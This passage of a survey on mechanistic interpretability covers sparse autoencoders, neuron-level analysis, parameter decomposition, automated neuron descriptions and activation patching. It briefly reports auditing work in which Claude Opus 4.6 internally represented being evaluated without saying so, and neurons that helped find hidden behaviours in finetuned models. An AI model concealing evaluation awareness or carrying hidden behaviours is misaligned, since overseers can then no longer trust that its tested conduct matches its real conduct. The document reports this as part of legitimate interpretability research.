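Another problem is feature splitting. An SAE with more latents tends to replace a broad latent with several narrow ones. At the extreme, a transcoder with one latent for every training example would be a lookup table. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) trained transcoders with about 4,000 and 32,000 latents on the same small model. The transcoders used nearly all their latents at both sizes, and a check of the latents' directions confirmed that the larger transcoders were splitting features rather than discovering new ones. The number of features such a method finds therefore depends partly on how many latents its user chooses.

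Features can also absorb one another. Suppose one latent stands for "starts with S" and another for the word "short", and their directions are perpendicular. On the word "short", both should be active, which incurs a sparsity penalty of 2λ. But if the "short" latent points halfway between the two directions, it can represent both features alone, with a penalty of only 1.41λ. The penalty therefore favors silencing the "starts with S" latent on "short", even though the word starts with S. Someone who treats that latent as a detector for words starting with S will find unexpected exceptions.

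A readable latent is also weak evidence that an explanation is correct. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that SAEs and several other methods can give plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The title refers to a brain-scanning experiment in which standard statistics found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon.

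In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that SAEs had done poorly at detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, including kinds of prompt that were missing from the training data. An ordinary linear probe on the raw activations worked better than probes built from SAE latents, and the team cut back its research on SAEs. In December, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) described the team's wider move away from ambitious reverse-engineering. Researchers also use SAEs to find things that nobody has thought to label, which the experiment did not test. A probe can't do this because it needs labelled examples of what it is looking for.

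### The return to neurons

If neurons are readable, researchers can skip this second network and its errors. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that MLP neurons are as sparse as SAE latents, in the sense that few of them matter at once. This sparsity was supposed to be the advantage of SAEs. They also found that circuits of about 100 neurons can control some behaviours.

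Cammarata's October essay goes further by disputing the evidence for superposition. Cammarata had helped to find the original example, published in *Zoom In*, in which a car feature in the image classifier InceptionV1 seemed to spread into a group of unrelated dog neurons. The discoverers took this to mean that the network was storing the car feature in the dog neurons for later neurons to recover. But according to Cammarata, no later neuron reads that combination, and no one seems to have published a second circuit of this kind.

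The last layer of InceptionV1 was the other main reason for pessimism, since almost none of its neurons made sense. Cammarata blames faults in the architecture, which made later layers overflow, and weak tools, which made the result look worse. After ordinary architectural improvements, with the same training data and model size, 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The small versions had coarser neurons, such as one for cars in place of several for different kinds of car. If superposition were at work, a network short of room would probably combine unrelated features instead.

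On this account, most of the remaining confusion comes from what Cammarata calls recursive generalisation. A neuron that detects "iy" comes to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only "iy" and "do it yourself" would call the neuron polysemantic.

The essay's evidence for language models comes from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles have a single main job, though many of these also have related minor uses. Roughly 7% do two related jobs, and the auditors still can't make sense of the remaining 2 to 4%. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

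A pole is either the positive or the negative side of a neuron's activation. A neuron that does one thing when its activation is positive and something unrelated when it is negative therefore counts as two clean poles, although earlier researchers might well have called it polysemantic. Counting this way is sensible if the rest of the network can distinguish the two signs, but it makes the 90% figure hard to compare with older ones.

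Cammarata has doubts about the number too. It depends on what counts as one thing, and on how far down the list of weak activations you look. A Trump neuron responds weakly to MAGA hats, and a Titanic neuron to other voyages and to steam engines. The tools also make mistakes. One looked only at earlier text, so it missed that some apparently unrelated activations of the Titanic neuron came just before the word "boat". Cammarata included the figure as a rough guide because early reviewers felt lost without one.

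Goodfire's companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), has firmer measurements from a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many separate MLP blocks, called experts. Ablating the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations at each step raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. The researchers also tested written descriptions of the neurons, traced what drives each neuron and what uses its output, and grouped these patterns into modes. Most neurons had a single mode or one that mattered far more than the others, though the researchers acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

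### Three objections to neurons

In November 2026 Shone and Dunlap, working in Anthropic's Fellows programme, tested the three main reasons researchers had given for abandoning neurons. They studied what a neuron adds to the residual stream, whereas earlier work had mostly studied what makes it active. Under their approach, a neuron that is active for both a password cracker and an evangelist has a single role, because it adds "John" in both cases.

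They read a neuron's output vector with the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output of a calculation changes when you nudge each input. The J-lens averages these tables over many positions in text to show which concepts a direction in the middle of a model tends to promote later on. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, reported that some positions contribute very noisy numbers that corrupt the average, and built an improved version that sorts activations into groups and mostly discards the bad ones.

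One objection to writing explanations in neurons was that the same neuron is active on unrelated inputs. Shone and Dunlap agree, but in the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. A neuron may have several possible meanings as long as the context determines which one applies, but an explanation that uses the neuron must include how the context does this.

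Another objection was that each layer seems to represent concepts in its own way, so a neuron's output would not mean the same thing in a different layer. To test this, the researchers moved neurons' outputs to other layers and checked whether they had the same effect. The meaning stayed roughly the same across most layers.

The remaining objection was that a model spreads each fact over many neurons. Shone and Dunlap's experiments partly support this, since they usually had to switch off many neurons before the model got a fact wrong. But those neurons generally stood for concepts related to the fact, so a person could still understand how the model recalled it, though the explanation would be longer.

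In practical tests, neurons had much the same weakness as SAEs. Shone and Dunlap detected harmful text using neurons chosen by what activates them and what they add, with no further training. This generally worked better than searching for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons also steered models about as well as trained methods did, and helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in finetuned models.

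### Readable parts and unexplained behaviour

Critics of the return to neurons mostly accept that many neurons are readable, but they argue that a collection of readable neurons does not necessarily explain any of a model's complicated behavior.

The choice depends partly on how many neurons an explanation would have to include. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measures how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep the rise in loss within Goodfire's 2.9% limit. Bigger models need a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the total number of neurons grows 36-fold, so the number needed per token rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number needed also rises with size in the other three families of dense models (those without a router), though only 1.4-fold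 in IBM's Granite.

Even with a perfect one-line description of every neuron, an account of how the largest Gemma 3 model predicts one token would be 286,000 lines long. Fewer neurons would probably be enough, since keeping those with the strongest activations is a crude way to choose them. Arora and colleagues found circuits of only 100 neurons, but each covers one narrow behaviour. A full account of a prediction also has to cover grammar, topic, formatting and everything else that affects the next token.

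inneratom-ai also found that Goodfire's 7.8% leaves out an expert that is always on. With that expert included, the same rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons, or 12% if you rank them all together. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent tidiness came from the router, which had already sorted the tokens before the neurons saw them. Nobody has yet run that check on the model Goodfire used, and inneratom-ai's promised test of the 90% figure is still to come.

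*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that people took up mechanistic interpretability partly to anticipate bad behaviour in situations nobody has tried, whereas the results for neurons hold for the prompts researchers did try. One of Goodfire's own examples supports this concern: a neuron that is normally about Colorado has a rare second mode for "tornado", which a smaller sample of text could easily have missed.

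A near-perfect formula for four of the 16 neurons in ARC's 432-parameter network still left most of the mechanism unexplained, which suggests that the critics' general point is right.

### Taking the weights apart

Neurons exist only in MLP layers, so an explanation written in neurons leaves out attention. The usual unit for attention is the head, but a model can spread one computation over several heads.

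Parameter decomposition applies to both kinds of layer, because both are made of weights. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) argues that if training writes mechanisms into the weights, the weights are a natural place to look for them. The method aims to split a network's weights into components that add up to the original weights. Each component should be as simple as possible, and only a few should be needed on any one input.

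Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD), the first method of this kind, appeared in early 2025. Each of its components was as large as the whole network, so 100 components took 100 times as much memory as the network itself. Users also had to guess in advance how many components an input needs, and the method gave poor results if they guessed badly.

Stochastic Parameter Decomposition (SPD) removed both problems. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, split each weight matrix W into subcomponents of the simplest possible kind:

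W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each subcomponent measures how far its input points along one direction, v, and adds that multiple of another direction, u, to the matrix's output. There can be more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns, so the method can handle superposition.

A small helper network then predicts how important each subcomponent is on a given input, as a number g between 0 and 1. SPD multiplies each subcomponent by a random number between g and 1, runs the network with the altered weights, and compares the output with the original. If g is 1, the subcomponent stays fully on. If g is 0, SPD may remove all of it, some of it or none. Training minimises a weighted sum of three things:

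- the difference between the original weights and the sum of the subcomponents
- the change in the network's output under the random ablations (measured for the whole network and for one layer at a time)
- the sizes of the importance values g

The last of these pushes SPD to call everything unimportant, and the second punishes it whenever that is false.

The random amounts prevent a lookup table from scoring well. Such a table would have a separate component for every input, which reproduces the right output on that input and is marked as unimportant on all others. If each component were tested with all the others switched off, the table would score perfectly, though it has nothing to do with how the network works. When some of the supposedly unimportant components are partly on, they interfere and ruin the output.

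SPD can be tested on toy networks, where the correct decomposition is known. On the network that stores five features in two dimensions, Bushnaq and colleagues allowed SPD up to 20 subcomponents. It used five, one for each feature, pointing in the correct directions and within about 1% of the correct size. APD's components had been about 10% too small. The researchers then inserted an extra layer that passes its two inputs on unchanged. A transcoder could keep splitting such a layer into ever finer latents, but SPD found only the two subcomponents the layer needs.

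A harder toy network computes 100 simple functions with 50 neurons, using several neurons for each function. Neurons are the wrong unit here because each one helps compute more than one function. SPD found 100 subcomponents in the weights leading into the neurons, one per function. For the weights leading out, it found a single block that every function shares, whereas APD had found 100 separate pieces. The researchers think APD was wrong, but they weren't sure of the right answer beforehand, so this part of the test is weaker than the others.

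### From toys to a small language model

In addition to random ablations, the 2026 successor, adVersarial Parameter Decomposition (VPD), searches for the most damaging combination of ablations, which random sampling seldom finds. Another new loss term discourages subcomponents that are important on many inputs, which helps to split those that combine two functions.

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, leaving out the matrices that turn tokens into vectors and back. They allowed 38,912 subcomponents, and VPD used 9,972 of them, about 205 on each token. When they repeated the decomposition with between half and four times as many subcomponents available, the number in use hardly changed, so the method does seem to avoid feature splitting.

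The next table shows how well the decomposed model performs. Its last column gives the fraction of training the original model had completed when it performed equally well.

| Subcomponents switched on | Loss | Training compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| All, with unimportant ones reduced at random | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
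| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The 205 subcomponents per token therefore do about as well as the model did when its training was 12% complete. The comparable figure for replacing a single layer of GPT-4 with an SAE of 16 million latents was 10%, though the models are so different that the comparison is loose. VPD needed fewer active parts than transcoders to reach the same quality when each method was trained on its usual objective, but it had no clear lead when the objectives were matched.

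VPD adds most in the attention layers. In the second layer, one pair of subcomponents makes the model attend to recent tokens through several heads at once. Ablating the subcomponent in the pair that acts on the current token greatly reduced attention to recent tokens, while ablating other subcomponents of the same matrix had little effect. Someone who studied the heads one at a time would have found the strongest head and might have mistaken it for the whole mechanism.

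A few subcomponents seemed to do two unrelated jobs, depending on whether the input pointed along v or against it, much like the two poles of a neuron. VPD's guarantee against cheating is also weak in practice. A 20-step search for a damaging combination of "unimportant" subcomponents changed the output moderately (a divergence of 0.83), but a 160-step search wrecked the model's predictions (a divergence of 25). Bushnaq and colleagues argue that some of this is harmless, because a long search can exploit noise that would never otherwise matter, but they have no settled view of how much robustness is enough. Until they do, it is unclear whether explanations of single inputs can be safely combined into an explanation of the whole model.

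Editing the model is a practical test of whether the parts are real. The researchers found a subcomponent that handles emoticons and changed its output direction so that the model would complete them with the letter "o". This worked, but a standard finetuning method given 947 examples had the same effect and did less damage elsewhere. The researchers had also chosen emoticons because so few subcomponents handle them.

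VPD's circuits show which subcomponents influenced which others on an input, and how strongly, but not the functions that connect them. Nobody can therefore calculate the model's output from a circuit without running the original model. The missing functions mostly describe what happens when several subcomponents feed the same neuron, and Bushnaq and colleagues have only begun to study them.

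## How are single neurons and features described, and how is a description tested?

Researchers have to find out what each neuron or feature does, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct alone has 458,752 MLP neurons. Since 2023 they have mostly used other language models to write automated descriptions, which are short texts about what a neuron or feature responds to or does. The public website Neuronpedia collects these descriptions. By November 2026 it had 8.6 million neurons from nine models and 1.3 million community explanations, according to its blog, *The Residual Stream* (2026).

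### Describe, simulate, score

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, built the pipeline that most later work follows. GPT-4 wrote descriptions of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, a much smaller model, and then used the descriptions to predict the neurons' activations. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, set out the steps:

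1. Run GPT-2 XL on 50,000 passages and record the neuron's activation on every token.
2. Show the explainer (GPT-4) the 20 passages with the strongest activations, and ask for a short description.
3. Give the simulator (also GPT-4) only this description and some test passages, and have it predict the activation on each token, from 0 to 10.
4. Score the description by how well the predictions match the real activations.

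The usual score is the Pearson correlation. If aᵢ is the actual activation on token i, sᵢ is the simulated one, and ā and s̄ are their averages, then:

score = Σ(sᵢ − s̄)(aᵢ − ā) / √[Σ(sᵢ − s̄)² × Σ(aᵢ − ā)²]

A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the activations, and a score near 0 means the description does not help predict them.

EleutherAI, a research group that works on open models, gives the example of a feature that activates on the word "stop" after "don't" or "won't". Suppose the explainer describes it as "the word 'stop'", which is too broad, and the test passage is "Don't stop at the bus stop". With one token per word, the activations are:

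actual: 0, 10, 0, 0, 0, 0

simulated: 0, 10, 0, 0, 0, 10

The numerator is 66.7 and the denominator is 105.4, so the score is 0.63. But if the passage had ended at "bus", the predictions would have been perfect and the same wrong description would have scored 1. Passages chosen because they activate the feature strongly will contain plenty of "don't stop" and few bus stops, so the score depends heavily on how the test passages are chosen. EleutherAI concludes that simulation scoring favours recall (covering most of the text that activates the feature) over precision (leaving out text that doesn't). Bills and colleagues had also found a "don't stop" neuron in GPT-2, and noticed that GPT-4's descriptions tended to be too broad.

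Even with this leniency, most descriptions scored badly. OpenAI's announcement reports a score of at least 0.8 for just over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons, or about one in 300. Cammarata's figure of 1.7% comes from the same project but is based on a more generous measure. Most of the well-described neurons were not very interesting, and scores fell as the model under study got larger.

A neuron may score low because it has no short description, because the explainer failed to find one, or because the simulator misapplied a good one. The team also searched for easily described directions in activation space by alternately writing a description and adjusting the direction to fit it. In one layer, the average score was 0.147 for neurons and 0.718 for these directions. But such a search can find high-scoring directions whether or not the network uses them.

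### Transluce's description models

Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, described every MLP neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for the research lab Transluce. They treated each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, which was sometimes informative. For example, one neuron had its strongest positive activations on text about the east coast of the United States and its strongest negative ones on text about the Pacific Northwest.

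Their main improvement was to write 25 descriptions per neuron and keep the one with the highest score. For one neuron, they show five candidates based on passages in several languages. "Specific terms related to technical information or official documentation" scored 0.01, and a description about stability and reliability scored 0.08. The highest-scoring one, at 0.86, was a list of word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB". Asking the explainer to reason step by step lowered the scores, perhaps because it made the candidates less varied.

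Choi and colleagues then trained a smaller explainer on the highest-scoring descriptions. They also trained a small simulator, because scoring 25 candidates for every neuron with a large model would have been too slow. Each test set had the 20 passages that activated the neuron most strongly in text the explainer had not seen, and five random passages to penalise descriptions that were too broad.

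On 100 random neurons, the automated descriptions averaged 0.61, compared with 0.55 for a human expert who could try out several drafts on the simulator. When the researchers replaced their trained simulator with an ordinary prompted model, the same descriptions averaged only 0.38 and 0.34. Because scores depend so much on the simulator, Transluce's 0.61 can't be compared directly with OpenAI's average of about 0.15.

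Training the simulator can also teach it patterns in the wording of descriptions that a person wouldn't recognise. A description may then predict the neuron well but be of little use to a human reader. Bills and colleagues had the same worry and checked that people preferred the higher-scoring descriptions.

### Agents that run experiments

By 2026 several groups had built agents that study a neuron the way a person would, by making a guess about it, writing new text to test the guess, and revising it. The agent in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) keeps several competing descriptions of each feature. For each description, it writes 12 prompts that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that shouldn't. It then runs them through the model, scores the description on seven measures, and revises the weak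 points.

The explainer had described one feature as being about knowledge and understanding in technology and troubleshooting. The agent found that the feature responded to informal French, which the explainer had missed because the French passages happened to be about troubleshooting. For another feature, the agent was left with competing descriptions involving computer code and medical research, so it reported that no single description was adequate. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) uses several agents to describe neurons of this kind, because a description written in one pass tends to miss some of the concepts a neuron responds to.

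Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's main result is less convincing than these cases. A revised description beat the original for 64% of features with GPT-4o mini as the agent's language model, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. But the agent could revise each description up to four times, and the original lost if any revision ranked higher. If all five descriptions were equally good, a revision would rank first 80% of the time by chance. The seven measures are also not an independent test, because the agent used them to guide its revisions.

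Some agents now describe whole circuits as well as individual features, according to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026).

### What each test can miss

Simulation is slow because it needs a prediction for every token. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) introduced five ways to score descriptions of SAE latents that take less compute, and two of them are now common. In a detection test, a judge model uses the description to predict which new passages activate the latent. In a fuzzing test, the judge sees passages with some tokens marked and predicts whether the marked tokens activate the latent. Unlike detection, fuzzing can expose a description that picks out the right passages for the wrong reason.

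Both tests depend heavily on the negative examples, which are the passages that shouldn't activate the unit. The description "the word 'stop'" will do very well at detection when the negatives are random text, because few random passages contain "stop". It will fail on negatives about bus stops and pit stops, which contain the word but shouldn't activate the unit. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's agent therefore writes negatives that resemble the positives.

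In an input-synthesis test, a language model writes new text from the description, and the researcher checks whether the text activates the unit. *SAGE* (2025), another agent system, calls its version "generative accuracy". Many sentences written from the description "the word 'stop'" will leave the feature inactive, so this test tends to catch descriptions that are too broad. It will usually miss those that are too narrow. Text written from "the word 'stop' after 'don't'" activates the feature every time, but the result doesn't show that "won't stop" activates it too. Detection on a varied set of real passages can find that omission, so the two tests are best used together.

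Researchers can also test how much a description's mistakes matter to the model. In ablation scoring, which Bills and colleagues considered the best standard, they replace the neuron's real activations with the simulated ones and measure how far the model's output probabilities move. They compare this with the effect of setting the neuron to its average:

ablation score = 1 − (change in output with simulated activations) / (change in output with the average activation)

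If substituting the average activation changes the output by 0.20 and substituting the simulated activations changes it by only 0.05, the score is 0.75. A description that gets the strong, influential activations right can score well despite many small errors. The method takes a lot of compute, so the team mostly used correlation, which they found to be a reasonable substitute.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to a whole vector of activations at once. One copy of the model turns the vector into text, a second copy turns the text back into a vector, and training rewards the pair when the two vectors match. The texts helped Anthropic's auditors find cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 internally represented that it was being evaluated but didn't mention it. But a good reconstruction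 shows only that the second copy could recover the vector from the text. Training doesn't directly reward the texts for being readable or true, and the researchers checked their main findings with other methods.

### Triggers and effects

Nearly all of these tests concern what activates a unit. Even a perfect description of what activates it can leave out what the unit does. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that activates on full stops. It might make the next word start with a capital letter or help count sentences, and the same passages would activate it in either case.

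The "John" neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is a real example. Shone and Dunlap point out that Transluce's description of when it activates doesn't mention John, although the neuron adds "John" in the cases they studied. Reading the output weights alone would also be misleading. This neuron's gate is open only when its activation is negative, so it adds the reverse of its output vector, and you need to know something about the trigger to get the direction of the effect right.

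A description of a neuron's effect makes different predictions. If the neuron adds "John", switching it off should make "John" less likely as the name of the fourth Gospel's author. Ablation scoring doesn't test this, because it measures whether someone can predict the neuron's activations closely enough to replace them, and the network's own weights then produce the effect. Paulo and colleagues included intervention scoring for this reason. The researcher changes a feature's activation and judges whether the resulting change in the model's output makes sense.

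*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang et al., 2023) tested OpenAI's descriptions in two ways. The first test treated each description as a claim that the neuron activates on every text that refers to a certain concept and on no others. The second treated it as a claim that the neuron carries that concept through the network, so that changing the neuron should change how the model handles the concept. Even the descriptions in which GPT-4 was most confident had high error rates, and the neurons had little or no causal effect of the kind described.

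Some newer work considers both what activates a neuron and what its output does. For their practical tests, Shone and Dunlap chose neurons using the passages that activated them most strongly, their automated descriptions, and the J-lens, which shows what a neuron's output tends to promote. None of these is sufficient by itself, but a neuron whose trigger and effect both fit a proposed role is a much better candidate than one supported only by a persuasive list of passages.

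### Goodfire's study of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B

Tigges and colleagues used research agents to describe neurons in a model far larger than GPT-2 XL. Ablating the weakest 92.2% of activations had raised this model's loss by only 2.9%, and most of a neuron's influence came from activations above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd. They therefore focused on describing these extremes.

A judge model then used the descriptions in three tests:

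- In detection, it predicted whether a neuron would fire in a passage, with 95% accuracy against random text.
- In simulation, it predicted the strong activations token by token. When the researchers put these predictions in place of an ablated neuron, they recovered 73% of the damage that could be recovered.
- In input synthesis, it wrote text that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

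These results are much better than anything in OpenAI's 2023 project, although the tests and models differ too much for a direct comparison. The simulation result is the most important because it shows that the descriptions contain information that matters to the model's computation. The input synthesis result is also impressive, since the judge couldn't have succeeded by copying a passage from the corpus.

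The 95% accuracy is easier to achieve than it sounds. For the neuron that is normally about Colorado, the description "places in the American West" would separate most of its passages from random text. Testing against random text therefore can't show whether a description is precise enough to tell Colorado from Utah. High accuracy can also hide many false alarms when the neuron is rarely active. If a neuron fires strongly in one passage out of 1,000, and the judge is wrong about 5% of passages of either kind, the judge will raise about 50 false alarms for every real case it finds.

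The 73% is a share of the recoverable damage at high activations. It excludes damage that no simulation could repair and the 94% of a neuron's activations that lie between the two extremes. Tigges and colleagues found that the descriptions are less precise for weaker activations. They argue that the model depends less on these activations, and the 2.9% rise in loss supports this on average. But a small rise in loss can accompany a large drop in ability, as it did with SAEs.

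The 73% measures how well a description makes up for the loss of one neuron while the rest of the network runs normally. A harder test would replace many neurons with simulations at once. If every simulation were slightly wrong, the errors might cancel out or build up from layer to layer, and the results for single neurons don't show which. A complete explanation made of such descriptions would need to pass this harder test.

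### Top examples and the choice of dataset

The explainer in OpenAI's pipeline saw 20 of 50,000 passages, or 0.04%. Choi and colleagues also used only the examples with the strongest activations. They sometimes found that the behaviour they wanted to understand depended on weaker activations, which their descriptions didn't cover. For example, some "bible" neurons were active on text with no connection to the Bible. They suggest that superposition may be responsible, in which case this misfiring could be a source of errors in the model.

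Cammarata is less worried about weak activations and found that, counting only strong ones, about 97% of neurons in some small samples were not arbitrary mixtures. To settle the matter, researchers could show the explainer examples from the whole range of activations and report scores separately for each part of the range. Choi and colleagues expected this to be a simple change to their pipeline.

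Descriptions also depend on which text the researcher collected. Shone and Dunlap list this among the reasons for the move away from neurons, citing work from 2021 in which explanations changed with the dataset. Looking at a neuron's effect reduces the problem, because its output weights are the same whatever text the researcher uses. Some dependence remains, since the J-lens is an average over text. Choi and colleagues mixed a million chatbot conversations with text from the web, reasoning that a chat model might use some neurons only in chats. This is sensible, but it only covers situations that someone thought to include. For that reason, testingthewaters objects to relying on such results to anticipate new behaviour.

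### Random networks and known answers

A description that is accurate on new text may still reveal nothing about what the network has learned. When researchers trained sparse autoencoders on transformers with random weights, the descriptions of the latents scored about as well as those from trained transformers. This could happen because every token still has its own vector in a random network, so a random unit responds to some tokens more than others. If its strongest activations all fall on "stop", the description "the word 'stop'" is accurate and will get a good score, even though the pattern comes from the text and the way the network receives it rather than from training.

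A high score shows that a unit's activity is predictable, but it doesn't show that the unit reflects something the network learned. To show that, researchers need to run the same pipeline on a copy of the network with random weights and report how much better the trained network scores. They can also measure whether ablating the unit makes the trained network worse at its task, since a random network can't do the task to begin with. Measuring only how much the output changes isn't enough, because ablating a unit changes a random network's output too.

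The opposite check is to give the pipeline a unit whose role is already known. Bills and colleagues wrote "neuron puzzles", which are artificial activation patterns with known answers. *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (2023) used them to compare ways of prompting the explainer, by measuring how close each description came to the true one. Atkinson and Feucht describe another method that recovered 88% of the known answers for artificial text detectors, and about 67% when the researchers added a lot of noise or restricted the text it could use. They suspect that even 67% is too high, because the example text came from the same dataset as the answers. Real neurons may also be much messier than any puzzle a researcher would write.

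### Statistical guarantees

Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, work out how many examples it takes to trust a description in a simplified version of the problem. They treat a description as a choice from a fixed list of concepts, such as "cat" or "blue feather". For each concept, they measure how well its presence in a set of images matches the neuron's activity, and they choose the concept that matches best.

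This is machine learning in reverse. Training searches for a network that fits human labels, while here the researcher searches for a label that fits part of a network. Standard results about learning from samples therefore carry over. If the images are independent random draws from some population, then with probability at least 1 − δ:

true match of the chosen concept ≥ true match of the best concept − 2r

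The margin r shrinks as the number of images n grows. It increases slowly with the number of concepts K, because a longer list offers more chances for a lucky match. When the measure is accuracy (how often the concept is present exactly when the neuron is active):

r = √[ln(2K/δ) / 2n]

With 1,000 concepts, 10,000 images and δ = 0.05, r is 0.023, so we can be 95% confident that the chosen concept is within 4.6 percentage points of the best on the list.

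Some other measures need far more data when the concept is rare. One is AUROC, the probability that the neuron is more active on a random image with the concept than on one without it. For AUROC, Yan and colleagues' formula has an extra factor of ρ(1 − ρ) in the denominator, where ρ is the share of images with the concept. If that share is one in 1,000, the same 10,000 images give a 2r of about 1.46. AUROC never exceeds 1, so the guarantee rules nothing out. Getting 2r back to 4.6 points would take around 10 million images.

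Accuracy avoids this problem, and it converged fastest in Yan and colleagues' simulations. But it can be nearly meaningless for a rare concept. In one of their simulated cases, the neuron is active on 5% of images and the concept is present in 0.1%. Out of 100,000 images, these are the expected numbers:

| | Concept absent | Concept present |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron inactive | 94,990 | 10 |
| Neuron active | 4,910 | 90 |

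The accuracy is 95.1%, although the concept is present in only 1.8% of the images that activate the neuron. A concept that appears in no image would score 95.0%. More data would make the 95.1% more precise but would not improve the description.

Yan and colleagues also measure stability, which is whether a different sample of images would have led to the same concept. They draw many new samples from the original set of images, choose a concept for each sample, and report a set of concepts designed to include the right one with a stated probability. A neuron's description is stable if this set contains only one concept, but the top concept may be unreliable if the set contains many.

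Their experiments use vision models, and language models write descriptions freely instead of choosing them from a list. The guarantee could still apply if researchers write all the candidate descriptions before collecting the test passages. Transluce's 25 descriptions of a neuron would then be a list of 25 concepts. The judge's decisions about which passages fit a description would also have to be reliable, since the guarantee assumes they are correct.

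The guarantee covers only the population the sample came from. Yan and colleagues imagine a chest X-ray model with a neuron that seems to represent cloudy lungs but actually responds to markings used by particular hospitals. If the markings and cloudy lungs nearly always occur together, both concepts will match the neuron almost equally well, and more X-rays from the same hospitals will hardly help show which one it responds to. Someone would have to edit the markings out of the images and see whether the neuron still responds.

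## How is a mechanism traced through a network?

Even a perfect description of every neuron would leave out how the neurons work together. To find a circuit, researchers must work out which parts matter for a behaviour and what those parts pass to one another. Their basic tool is activation patching, which copies a part's activation from one run of the network into another.

### Activation patching

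*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) explains activation patching with two prompts. The clean prompt is "The Eiffel Tower is in", which the model should complete with "Paris". The corrupted prompt is "The Colosseum is in", which it should complete with "Rome". The researcher runs the model on both prompts and saves the activations from the clean run. The researcher then runs the corrupted prompt again, but replaces the activation of one part of the model with that part's saved activation. If this moves the answer towards "Paris", the part carries information that matters to the answer.

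Researchers usually measure the effect in logits, the scores a model gives to possible next tokens before it turns them into probabilities. If D is the logit for "Paris" minus the logit for "Rome", then:

effect = (D_patched − D_corrupted) / (D_clean − D_corrupted)

Here are some made-up logits for a test of one attention head:

| Run | "Paris" | "Rome" | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 15 | 10 | 5 |
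| Corrupted | 9 | 12 | −3 |
| Patched | 12 | 11 | 1 |

The effect is (1 + 3) / (5 + 3) = 0.5, so restoring this one head recovers half of the difference between the two prompts.

Measuring each head's effect as a change in probability would distort the comparison between heads. If "Paris" and "Rome" are the only candidates, a logit difference D of −3 gives "Paris" a probability of about 5%. A head that raises D by 2 lifts this to 27%, while a head that lowers D by 2 cuts it to just under 1%. Both heads change D by the same amount, but the second is easy to miss because it changes the probability much less. Zhang and Nanda recommend the logit difference partly because probabilities can hide parts of the network that make the right answer less likely.

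According to *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), copying clean activations into the corrupted run tests whether a part is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying corrupted activations into the clean run tests whether the part is necessary. For example, if two heads can each supply the answer alone, restoring either one brings the answer back, but corrupting only one changes nothing because the other still works.

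Results also depend on how the researcher corrupts the prompt. Some earlier studies added random noise to the landmark's name instead of swapping it for another. When Zhang and Nanda compared the two methods on factual questions in GPT-2 XL, noise made the most important MLP layers look two to five times as important as swapping did. They prefer swapping because noise may put the model into states it never reaches on ordinary text.

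### Path patching and the circuit for names

Activation patching can show that a head matters, but not which later parts use its output. Path patching tests one connection at a time. If head A comes before head B, the residual stream that B reads includes A's output. Leaving aside the MLP layers in between, path patching changes only B's copy of the stream:

input to B = original stream − A's original output + A's output on another prompt

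The researcher then recomputes everything after B. Any change in the answer must come from what A sends to B.

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, developed this method to explain how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The answer is "Mary", and the task is known as indirect object identification. One way to solve it is to list the names, cross out any that appear twice, and output the one that remains. Working backwards from the output, the researchers found heads that do roughly this:

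1. Name mover heads act at the end of the sentence. They attend to a name and copy it to the output.
2. S-inhibition heads stop the name movers from attending to "John" (the S stands for subject).
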